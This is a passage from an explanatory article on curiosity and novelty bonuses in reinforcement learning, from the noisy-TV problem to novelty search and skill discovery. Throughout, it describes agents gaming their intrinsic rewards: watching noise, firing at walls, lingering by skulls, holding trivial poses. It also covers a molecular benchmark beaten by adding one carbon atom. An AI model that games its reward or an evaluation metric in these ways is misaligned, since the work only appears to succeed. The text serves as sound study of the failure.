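The predictor's error is low on images like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty. The researchers first checked this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new examples of that other digit. The error fell as they included more examples of that digit in training.

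A predictor could in theory learn to copy the target perfectly on every image, which would reduce the bonus to zero everywhere. The digit test suggested that ordinary training does not generalize that far.

The method looked safe from noise because it addresses both causes of permanent error that Schmidhuber had described, randomness and a predictor's own limits. The target network removes the randomness because it always produces the same output for the same image, and the predictor doesn't have to guess what will happen next. The predictor can also have the same architecture as the target, so it is capable of matching it exactly. OpenAI concluded that this made the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem". But errors can still remain if training fails to find the best predictor, even when one exists.

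The reasoning holds up well for a television with a fixed set of channels. Once the predictor has learned the target's output for each picture, the bonus fades, even if the channels come up in random order. Static is harder because the predictor has never trained on the image it sees, so its error falls only if what it learned from earlier static carries over. Static did trap agents in later tests, and *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) found that when static was available on request, an agent did worse with the bonus than without it.

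In the 2018 experiments, the method averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

The researchers also trained an otherwise identical agent whose bonus came from predicting the features of the next image. It scored 400, and by the end of training it was going back and forth between two rooms. The cause was sticky actions, a standard precaution in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that agents can't memorize a fixed sequence of moves. In the middle of a room, an accidental extra step moves the character a few pixels. At a doorway, it can replace the whole screen with another room, and no model can predict when that will happen, so the doorway had the same effect on the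 agent as a noisy television.

Once the random-network agent had collected all the game rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stood between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that such moments are difficult to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor still makes errors on them. This explanation does not involve randomness. The bonus rewarded rare experiences, as intended, but these no longer helped the agent make progress.

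The researchers did foresee one way of gaming the task reward. They included bonuses from later games in the agent's expected bonus, so that a failed jump would not cancel the value of what it might discover in the next game. Treating the task reward the same way would have let the agent collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. They therefore estimated the two kinds of reward separately and cut off only the task reward at the end of each game.

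### Places that take effort to reach

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) counts an image as new only if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from any image in its memory. Changing the television channel takes one step, so the new picture should earn no bonus, however unpredictable it is.

The agent needs a way to judge these distances. The researchers trained a network on pairs of images from the agent's own experience, some close together in time and some far apart. For any new pair, the network estimates the probability that only a few steps separate the two images. During an episode, the agent compares its current view with up to 200 stored ones, and a near-maximum of the results gives a familiarity score C between 0 and 1. The bonus is

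bonus = α × (β − C)

where α sets its size and β is usually 0.5. A view close to something in memory has a C near 1 and costs the agent about 0.5α, while one far from everything in memory earns about 0.5α. The agent stores a view only if its bonus is above a threshold. If it stored every view, the one from the previous step would always be close by and nothing would ever look new.

The researchers compared this bonus with Pathak's in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes whose layout and wall textures changed with every episode. The standard controls include firing a laser-like gadget, which doesn't help with navigation. The agent with Pathak's bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap describe it marking the walls over and over instead of exploring. They say a model could in principle predict the marks, but that doing so seems to require more physics than the agent could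 learn. The marks were effectively random to this agent, like the digits of pi in Schmidhuber's example.

One experiment measured how much ground each agent covered in a maze with no task reward. The agent with Pathak's bonus scored 72, while an agent with no bonus, which had no reward to learn from, scored 191. Savinov's agent scored 475. An agent rewarded for each new square of the map it visited, tracked by its true position, scored 796.

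Removing the gadget hardly helped the agent with Pathak's bonus. It rose to 87, against 217 for the agent with no bonus, and now tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. The researchers guess that a small movement near a wall changes the view more than anything else the agent can do.

A bonus based on a true measure of ground covered can also distract an agent. In a task that involved collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, an agent rewarded for visiting new squares scored slightly lower than one with no bonus (8.97 against 9.41). The agent with the bonus sometimes ran around too much and missed objects.

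### Noise found and noise made

The leaves in the breeze move whether or not the agent is there, so a bonus that covers only the effects of the agent's actions can filter them out. Without that filter, the agent still has to find such noise and stay near it. The bonus will include the marks on the wall, because the agent makes them by firing, and it can do this wherever there is a wall. The doorway in *Montezuma's Revenge* lies between these two cases, since the game supplies the randomness but the agent chooses to stand where it has the largest effect. A language model is closer to the agent with the gadget, because it writes the text that its bonus depends on.

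Savinov and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise. They filled a quarter of the agent's view with static that changed at every step in one version and only when the agent used a special action in another. The table gives average scores in a maze where each visit to the goal was worth 10 points.

| Bonus | No static | Static changes by itself | Static changes on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
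| Pathak's prediction error | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Distance from memory, with the network trained alongside the policy | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| New squares of the map | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Part of the drop in score is unrelated to curiosity. The bonus for new squares doesn't depend on the picture, but the score of the agent trained with it still fell from 54.3 to about 35, probably because the static made it harder for the policy to see where it was going. The score fell about as much whether or not the agent controlled the static.

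The agent with the distance bonus scored less than half as high when it could change the static with a button as when the static changed by itself. It also scored lower with the button in an easier maze (18.9 against 28.2). A likely reason is that the distance network can learn to ignore static that changes at every step, since it differs in every pair of images, whether they are near or far apart. Static that stays the same until the agent changes it does give a clue to distance, because two images with the same pattern are probably close in time. Pressing the button would then make the current view look farther from those in memory than it is.

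The agent with Pathak's bonus did about equally badly in both versions, which is harder to explain. Its features should have filtered out the static that changed by itself, as they had in VizDoom. The weaker agents' scores varied a lot between runs, so gaps of two or three points in the table are weak evidence. Even so, the features gave no visible protection in these mazes, which changed with every episode, unlike the fixed VizDoom map.

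## 2019–2026: attempts to make curiosity ignore noise

A prediction error mixes things that a curiosity bonus ought to treat differently. Mavor-Parker and colleagues borrow a formula from statistics that splits the expected squared error into three parts:

total error = noise + bias + variance

A model's prediction error combines noise, bias and variance. Noise is randomness in the outcome itself. Bias is the error left over when a model cannot represent the right answer, as when a small network is trained to predict the digits of pi. Variance is how much the prediction depends on which data the model was trained on, and it shrinks as the data grow. A useful bonus would reward variance alone, but the agent observes only the total error. From 2019, researchers tried several ways to isolate variance.

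### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, estimated the variance by training five prediction models instead of one. The models start with different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the spread of their predictions:

bonus = average of ‖one model's prediction − mean of all predictions‖²

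In an unexplored room, the models have little data and make different predictions, so the bonus is high. The random light from the earlier examples is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability, so each model learns to predict about 0.5. The models are always wrong by about 0.5, but they agree, so the bonus fades. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses the same measure of disagreement to approximate expected information gain, which is how much an agent can expect to learn from an observation.

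The spread of the models' errors did much worse in the tests, although it looks like a similar measure. If the outcome is 0.5 and two models predict 0 and 1, their errors are equal, so the spread is zero even though their predictions are far apart.

In one test, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, but prediction error stayed higher for the random digits. Agents rewarded for disagreement also did better than agents rewarded for prediction error in the maze with the television and remote control and in Atari games with sticky actions.

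The bonus formula does not include the actual outcome, so an agent can compute the bonus before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this property to train a real robot arm, which then touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions. An arm trained on prediction error touched them in 1% of its actions, but it also used a less efficient training method.

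The bonus takes longer to fade when there is more noise. If each of the five models learns the average of its sample, the expected bonus for the random light after n observations is about 0.2/n, or 0.002 after 100. If the bonus is summed over a screen of 84 × 84 such lights (7,056 in total), the usual image size for Atari agents, it is still about 14 after 100 frames and takes about 700,000 frames to fall to 0.002. Predicting compressed features instead of pixels should reduce this problem, but an agent could still spend a long time at the screen before the models agree.

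### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, used one network with two outputs. The first predicts the next observation, and the second predicts the variance of that observation. The bonus is

bonus = ‖actual − predicted‖² − η × predicted variance

where η (eta) sets how much of the variance to subtract. For the random light, the squared error is always 0.25 and the variance is 0.25, so with η = 1 the bonus is zero.

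Nobody tells the network which errors are noise. It learns the variance by minimizing

error²/variance + λ × log(variance)

The first term penalizes a low variance where errors are large, and the second penalizes a high variance everywhere. The sum is smallest when the variance equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ = 1, the predicted variance matches the noise. With λ = 10, it is a tenth as large, so at η = 1 the agent still collects 90% of the original bonus for watching noise.

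Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world, where one action did nothing except fill about half of the agent's next view with random values. Their agent explored nearly as well with this noise as without it. An agent using ensemble disagreement also handled the noise, but one using random network distillation explored poorly.

The next test used *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, with the bonus as the only reward. The television was an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. This time it trapped the agents with ensembles as well as those with random network distillation, and only the agent with variance subtraction kept exploring. When the researchers replaced the photographs in *Mario* with random pixels, the ensembles did considerably worse. The researchers think both methods break down when the television can show many new images. Without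 a television, agents with random network distillation or inverse-model features did better than the agent with variance subtraction, because it predicted raw pixels.

The Atari game *Bank Heist* also contains a trap that no researcher added. Its banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and returns, and dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An agent with inverse-model features repeatedly drove in and out of the maze and dropped dynamite. Adding variance subtraction to that agent stopped this behavior. A version that predicted pixels robbed no banks, so the police did not chase it, and it drove around the maze undisturbed in very long episodes. It explored well but did not pursue the game's goal of robbing banks.

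The method depends on its settings. The table gives the number of new states visited in the grid world with η = 1.

| λ | No television | With television |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

In theory, λ = 1 should have been enough. The researchers found that the grid world's sparse observations make the network less likely to predict uncertainty, so λ has to be lower there. Of the five settings they tried in *Mario*, λ = 10 gave the greatest distance without a television (1,092) and the smallest with one (451). A trainer who tuned λ without the television would therefore have picked the setting most vulnerable to it.

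Variance estimates are also unreliable on data unlike the network's training data, which a curious agent is supposed to seek out. The output that estimates variance is trained on the total error, so its noise estimate may at first include errors that the model could still learn to correct.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) proposes rewarding the agent for outcomes that its model cannot explain in hindsight. The paper gives the example of a bet on a hidden die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that fact and the rules, the loss was certain. A player who did not know the rules could not explain the loss even afterwards, and could learn something from betting again.

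A network called the generator receives the state, the action and the actual outcome. It produces a hindsight vector, a list of 256 numbers meant to record how chance turned out. A second network, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the outcome from the state, the action and this vector. The full bonus is

bonus = weight × ‖actual − reconstructed‖² + overlap

where the overlap measures how much the vector reveals about the state and action. Without this term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into the vector. Every reconstruction would then be perfect, and nothing would earn a bonus. A third network estimates the overlap by learning to pick out the vector that belongs to a given state and action from a batch of others. In the experiments, the overlap term only helped to train the networks, and the agent's reward was the reconstruction error.

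For the random light, the vector can record whether the light is on or off. This reveals nothing about the previous state, so the overlap is zero, the reconstruction is perfect and the bonus disappears. If the light strictly alternated, the same vector would reveal the previous state, because "on" always follows "off". The overlap term pushes the generator to leave this information out, so the agent gets a bonus until the reconstructor has learned the pattern.

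Jarrett and colleagues added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting learned features of future frames. They tested it in a maze where doing nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels. The original agent got stuck doing nothing, and an agent using random network distillation also did much worse than without the noise, but the hindsight agent explored as well as before. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no task reward, the hindsight agent found most of the rooms, while the original made no progress. Without sticky actions, the two did about equally well, so the change did no obvious harm. These results come from three runs per setting.

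With sticky actions, the hindsight agent still found about 25% fewer rooms and scored about 75% lower. Sticky actions make the game harder to survive as well as harder to predict, and the hindsight method can only help with the unpredictability.

If the hindsight vector has too few numbers to describe the randomness, some noise stays in the reconstruction error and can still trap the agent. A larger vector is harder to keep free of predictable information, and any that leaks in reduces the bonus for real novelty. The researchers measured small amounts of both problems in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They point out that leftover error does little harm if spread evenly over the environment, but traps the agent if concentrated around particular objects.

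### Keeping only what the agent controls

In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried to keep noise out of the novelty measure altogether, working on tasks whose layout changes with every episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) shows that a novelty bonus computed over all of training does not always suit such tasks.

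RIDE, AGAC and NovelD, three earlier methods for environments whose layout changes between episodes, each combined a more complex bonus with a simple count of how often the agent had seen the current state in the same episode. The papers introducing them treated the count as a minor detail, but all three methods failed to learn when Henaff and colleagues removed it.

But counts can also fail. In MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game *NetHack*, each observation includes a clock showing how many steps have passed. No two observations in an episode are the same, so every state has a count of one. NovelD gives its bonus only the first time an agent sees a state, so it treated every step as a first visit and failed completely on these tasks. A household robot with a clock in its camera's view would have the same problem.

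The trainer can choose what to count, but the right choice depends on the task. Counting only the agent's position worked well for finding a way through rooms but failed on tasks that required using objects. Counting only the game's text messages had the opposite result.

Henaff and colleagues instead learned the features with an inverse model, as Pathak's 2017 bonus did. The clock advances whatever the agent does, so it is no help in identifying the action, and the features can leave it out. The bonus then compares the features of the current state, φ, with those from earlier in the episode:

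bonus = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = Σφφᵀ + λI

The matrix C records which combinations of features the agent has already seen, and λI is a constant added to its diagonal so that C has an inverse. If there are two features, λ is 1, and nine earlier states all had the features (1, 0), then C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another state with features (1, 0) earns a bonus of 1/10, a state with (0, 1) earns 1, and a state halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), earns 0.55. If each state had its own feature, the bonus would be about 1/N after N visits, so the formula extends counting to states that partly resemble earlier ones. The bonus is called elliptical because it grows as a state moves outside an ellipse fitted to the earlier ones.

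This bonus gave the best overall results on 16 MiniHack tasks, without hand-picked features. In simulations of real buildings, agents trained on it alone saw more of unfamiliar homes than agents trained on the alternatives. Results were much worse when the features came from a random network or when C covered all of training instead of one episode.

A television with a remote control remains a problem because inverse-model features retain information about what the agent's own actions cause. Suppose λ = 1 and each random picture produces a 256-dimensional feature vector of length 1 in a random direction. The bonus for a new picture then halves after about 256 pictures, whereas the bonus for one unchanging state would fall to 1/257 in the same time. The record also resets each episode, so the pictures earn the full bonus again.

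### Back to learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy of 1991, rewarding improvement instead of error, had been hard to apply to images. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to it with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. It updates the prediction model at intervals, and a second network, the error model, learns how large the previous version's error was on average for a given observation and action. The bonus is

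bonus = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

The logarithm makes halving a small error earn the same bonus as halving a large one. Both versions predict 0.5 for the random light, so their errors are equal and the bonus is zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that if a single earlier error replaces the average, the bonus can be negative even when the model has learned something. With the average, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and it is zero when no information is gained. The proof sets no upper limit on the bonus, so it does not rule out a large bonus for learning very little. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent from one step to the next.

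Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is already present from noise that the agent triggers. They tested both in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In the other, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Their agent reached 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method in both cases. Without noise, an agent rewarded for distance in time from the states in its memory did slightly better than theirs, reaching 1,276 places. The other methods' coverage fell most when the agent could trigger the noise.

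A second experiment used *MountainCar*, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The researchers added a control that froze the car and showed the agent random readings. The table gives the percentage of possible states each agent visited.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
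| Distance in time from memory (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Learned distance between states (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning Progress Monitoring's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but four of the six other methods beat it without noise. Its lead over ensembles in the noisy version is uncertain, since there were only five runs and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The agent with inverse-model features fell from near the top to last place, as expected when the agent controls the noise. Variance subtraction did badly even without noise, perhaps because its settings need tuning for each environment.

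The method measures progress only where the agent currently is, so the agent can still forget a room and earn the bonus again by relearning it.

### Measuring against the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang started from a reward that closes this loophole and that Schmidhuber had favored in 2006, the improvement in the model's predictions of everything the agent has seen so far. Computing it directly takes too long, but if one adds up the improvements over the whole of training without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel, much as the scores do in potential-based shaping. Each visit contributes only its error at the time minus its error at the end of training. The bonus, called Curiosity-Critic, is therefore

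bonus = current error − error that will remain after training

The second term is unknown during training, so a small network called the critic estimates it. The critic learns from the errors measured just after each update of the prediction model. It only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which should be easier than learning what will happen.

Older bonuses fit the same formula but estimate the error that will remain after learning more crudely. Rewarding raw prediction error amounts to setting that estimate to zero. Schmidhuber's one-step learning progress uses the error after one update as the estimate.

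Bhaskara and Wang tested the bonuses in a grid of 30 × 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half had fixed patterns, while those in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the prediction error on the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs, and the share of time each agent spent in the fixed half towards the end.

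| Bonus | Final error | Time in the fixed half |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.736 ± 0.063 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network as critic | 1.858 ± 0.080 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.912 ± 0.070 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation, given the cell's position | 2.220 ± 0.109 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 ± 0.377 | 42.6% |
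| One-step learning progress | 2.939 ± 0.398 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 ± 0.794 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.842 ± 0.212 | 1.3% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 ± 0.147 | about 0% |

One-step learning progress did worse on average than moving at random, though the results of individual runs overlap. As in the random light example, it still rewarded the agent for noise. Random movement is unusually effective here because the grid has no walls. In a maze, an agent moving at random would rarely reach the learnable part.

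The last column does not support the paper's explanation that visit counts did poorly because of time spent among the random patterns. The visit-count agent spent more time in the fixed half than the agent that moved randomly, yet ended with more than twice the error. The agent with separate estimates for each cell did well despite spending only 32% of its time in the fixed half. Which cells an agent visits, and in what order, must matter too.

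The comparison does not include ensembles or Learning Progress Monitoring, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method on images from games or 3D worlds.

The noise in this grid is also unusually easy to handle. A model that predicts 0.5 for every random pixel has the same error each time, about 7.07, so subtracting that figure leaves no bonus. Other noise produces errors that vary, which matters because Bhaskara and Wang set negative bonuses to zero. Suppose a light is on 10% of the time and the model correctly predicts 0.1. Its error is 0.1 when the light is off and 0.9 when it is on, or 0.18 on average. If a perfect critic subtracts that average, the bonus is −0.08 when the light is off and 0.72 when it is on, which averages zero. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average to 0.072 per step, or about 14 points in 200 steps, and this bonus never fades. Mavor-Parker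 and colleagues also removed negative bonuses in their grid world.

### Estimates as the next target

Each method estimates a substitute for novelty, and an agent can collect a bonus wherever that estimate is wrong in the agent's favor.

| Method | What it must estimate | Noise earns a bonus if | Real novelty earns too little if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | How much predictions still depend on the data | The models are slow to agree on noise | The models agree too soon |
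| Variance subtraction | The size of the noise | The estimate is too low | The estimate is too high |
| Hindsight | The part of an outcome that was due to chance | The vector misses some of it | The vector includes predictable parts |
| Controllable features | What the agent's actions affect | The agent can trigger the noise | Something important reveals nothing about the action |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | The previous version's average error | The estimate is too high | The estimate is too low |
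| Curiosity-Critic | The error that will remain | The estimate is too low | The estimate is too high |

Bhaskara and Wang point out that if the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps going back, and each visit gives the critic another chance to correct its estimate. But if the critic mistakes a learnable place for noise, the agent has little reason to return, and the estimate may stay wrong. Ensembles can fail in a similar way. Jarrett and colleagues note that an ensemble's models often settle on the same outputs too early, which would end the bonus before the agent has learned much.

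Repeated visits correct an estimate only if the network can recognize the same source of noise each time. In the grid, the critic received the cell's position, so it did not have to process the random pattern. Random network distillation had an error of 2.220 when it received the position and 6.842 when it received the pattern. Most of the other tests also tied the noise to one button or one wall, so a network could learn to discount that button or wall. It would not have this clue if the agent could produce noise in many different ways.

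## 2008–2024: rewarding behaviour for being different or interesting

A curiosity bonus depends on what an agent observes at each step. Some researchers instead rewarded whole behaviours for differing from one another. If such a bonus compares only where episodes end, it treats watching a random screen for 200 steps as one behaviour, however many images the agent saw. Researchers still had to choose which differences to reward, and several definitions rewarded trivial ones. By 2023, some were asking language models to judge what was interesting.

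### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed ignoring the task reward and searching only for new behavior. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies, copies the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeats. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. In novelty search, it measures how far a policy's behavior is from earlier behaviors:

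novelty = (1/k) × Σ distance to each of the k nearest earlier behaviors

The earlier behaviors come from the current population and from an archive of those that were novel when they first appeared. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has left. A few tight clusters placed far apart can raise an average taken over all distances, and using only the nearest neighbors avoids this problem.

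In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal. They described each behaviour only by the robot's final position. The experiment used squared distances, so if k is 2 and earlier robots ended 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor, a robot that ends at 1.5 metres has a novelty of 0.25 and one that ends at 10 metres has a novelty of 72.5. Distance to the goal does not affect either score.

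| What the algorithm rewarded | Outer walls | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | Complete | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | Complete | 4 of 40 |
| A new final position | Complete | 39 of 40 |
| A new distance from the goal | Complete | 11 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | Two removed | 2 of 100 |
| A new final position | Two removed | 5 of 100 |

Rewarding closeness to the goal led robots into dead ends and worked no better than selecting policies at random. Novelty search gave less reward for ending in a dead end once several robots had ended there.

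The method depended heavily on how the researchers described behavior. When they used the robot's distance from the goal instead of its position, most runs failed. A robot in a dead end can be exactly as far from the goal as one partway along the correct route, so the algorithm may not count the useful behavior as new. Removing two outer walls hurt performance even more. Robots could then wander into the empty area outside and end somewhere new each time, without learning to get through the maze.

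The amount of detail in the description mattered less. Recording 200 points along each robot's path, or 400 numbers in all, did not significantly slow the search. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to their algorithm, which starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds connections, so that simple behaviours come before chaotic ones. A policy that starts as a large network lacks this order, so the result may not apply to it.

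Novelty search also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, describing its behavior by its position at each second. At first, falling over in a new way was enough to score well. Once the robots had fallen in most of the easy ways, they had to stay upright to do anything new. The best controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 meters when the algorithm rewarded distance directly.

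In both experiments, the researchers chose a description that suited the task. Adding the robot's last camera image to the maze description could have brought back the noisy television problem, because every episode that ended in front of the television would have looked new.

### Skills that a classifier can recognize

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, wanted a reward for varied behavior that did not need a hand-designed distance. Their method trains one policy to perform a fixed number of skills. At the start of each episode, the program picks a skill number at random and gives it to the policy, which acts on that number until the episode ends. A classifier looks at each state the agent reaches and guesses the number. The policy's reward is

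reward = log q(skill | state) − log p(skill)

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and p is how often the program picks it.

With ten equally common skills, p is 0.1. A classifier that does no better than chance gives the correct skill a probability of 0.1, so the reward is zero. The reward rises to 1.61 at a probability of 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 2.30 (log 10) at certainty. The second term also keeps the reward from being negative when the classifier does better than chance. Without that term, a policy would earn the most reward by ending every episode as soon as possible.

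As the classifier and the policy train together, the classifier gets better at recognizing skills and the policy learns to perform them in more recognizable ways. Without a task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and do flips, and a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk in curves.

Eysenbach and colleagues also fixed the probability of each skill, because an earlier method that learned these probabilities soon ended up using just a handful of skills. It picked the most distinctive skills more often, so only those improved.

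### Why a slight change of pose can earn the full reward

The classifier reward is an estimate of the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the skill:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here S is the state, Z is the skill and H is entropy. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty after seeing it. With ten equally common skills, H(Z) is always log 10, so the policy can raise the total only by lowering H(Z | S), which reaches zero when every state identifies its skill. The formula does not include the distance between states.

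Suppose each of the ant's ten skills is to stand still with one leg at a slightly different angle. If the classifier can tell the angles apart, the ant earns 2.30 per step for as long as it holds the pose. Running in ten different directions earns the same amount per step once the paths have separated. Multiplying every distance by a thousand would not change the mutual information, so the ant gains nothing by running farther, and standing still is easier to learn.

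Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that slightly different skills could be distinguishable without being meaningfully diverse, so they added a reward for acting randomly. If the ant's legs shake by ten degrees, the classifier confuses poses that are five degrees apart, and the skills have to move farther apart. But they only have to move far enough for the classifier to distinguish them despite the shaking.

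"Diversity Is All You Need" derives the best solution for a grid with two skills, in which each skill wanders at random through its own half, so the agent's position always reveals the skill. Two skills that stood still on neighboring squares would earn just as much from the classifier, which only rewards skills for being easy to tell apart. Only the reward for randomness favors wandering, and it had a weight of 0.1 in the paper's robot experiments.

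The method has some protection against noise. Random images on a screen don't depend on which skill the program picked, so watching them earns no reward. But the program could still earn reward from a television with selectable channels by having each skill switch to its own channel and stay there.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggested giving the classifier only part of the state when a trainer knows what kind of skill will be useful. In a navigation task, they gave it only the ant's center of mass, so the skills had to differ in where the ant went, and this improved the results. However, the trainer then has to choose by hand how to describe behaviour, as in novelty search.

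### Tying the reward to distance

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that the pose problem occurs in practice. When they trained the ant with the classifier method, it learned to take up various postures without going anywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues had seen the ant jump and walk, but their ant had a fixed list of skills, while Park's received each skill as a pair of numbers that could take any value.

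Park and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers. The skill z is a direction in the same space, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The dot product is largest when φ changes in the direction of z. The network could make this reward as large as it liked by giving out bigger numbers, so Park and colleagues constrained it:

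‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

This is a Lipschitz constraint. It means that φ can never place two states farther apart than they really are.

Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z, because the intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. A loop therefore earns nothing. Shaping requires the last score to be zero, but here the researchers want to reward the difference between the first and last scores. If z has length 1, moving a leg by 0.1 units earns at most 0.1 over the whole episode, however long the ant holds the pose, while walking 50 units can earn up to 50.

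The ant learned to walk far from its starting point in almost every direction, and a simulated humanoid learned to walk and run. Park and colleagues divided the floor into squares and counted how many the robots visited in 200 episodes. Their method covered more squares than every earlier method they tested, including versions whose classifiers received only the robot's position. It also earned the most reward in four tasks that involved walking to one or more goals. For some of these tasks, the robots needed no further training because the program could pick the skill that pointed towards the goal.

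These tests all measured travel, which the new reward encourages. They do not show that the skills differed in other ways, and Park and colleagues say this version mostly learned to move as far as possible. A second version, with a fixed list of skills, was more varied. Its 16 ant skills included five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

The version with a list of skills needed another fix. A common way to number four skills is to give each a code with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). If the ant ran 40 units in the same direction for every skill, φ could record that distance in the first position. The reward would be 40 for the first skill and zero for the others, so the ant would average 10 with a single behavior. Park and colleagues replaced the zeros with −1/3. The reward for the same run is then 40 for the first skill and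 −13.3 for each of the other three, which averages to zero.

Distance works as a reward only if it reflects meaningful changes. In camera images, turning on a light changes nearly every pixel, while a small but useful movement of the hand may change very few. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint may not encourage active behavior when an agent sees only pixels.

### One more carbon atom

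*GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of standard tests for neural networks that propose new drug molecules. According to *A Standardized Benchmark for Molecular Design*, the novelty score is the share of generated molecules that do not appear in the training data. Other tests check whether the molecules are chemically valid, whether they differ from one another, and whether their properties resemble those of known molecules.

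*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) introduced AddCarbon, a program that contains no neural network. It takes a known molecule, inserts one carbon atom and keeps the result if it is valid and not in the training data. For example, chemists can write ethanol as CCO, and adding one C gives CCCO, which is propanol. If the training data contained ethanol but not propanol, the benchmark would count propanol as completely new.

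AddCarbon's scores in the table come from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, and the other generators' scores come from *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments*. The LSTM and the VAE are two types of neural network. The best possible score is 1.

| Measure | AddCarbon | LSTM | VAE | Copies of known molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
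| Uniqueness | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Novelty | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Similarity of properties | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

Copies of known molecules score well on every measure except novelty, and adding one atom to each copy raises the novelty score from zero to the maximum. According to Renz and colleagues, AddCarbon, which does this with a carbon atom, beat every other model in their comparison except the LSTM because the novelty measure is permissive.

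Together, the scores favor changing a known molecule as little as possible. Any difference satisfies the novelty test, but a larger one risks making the molecule invalid or unlike known ones. The researchers wrote the program by hand, but training a policy on the same scores would reward the same trick. A score for distance from the nearest known molecule would at least distinguish a small change from a large one.

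### Asking a language model what is interesting

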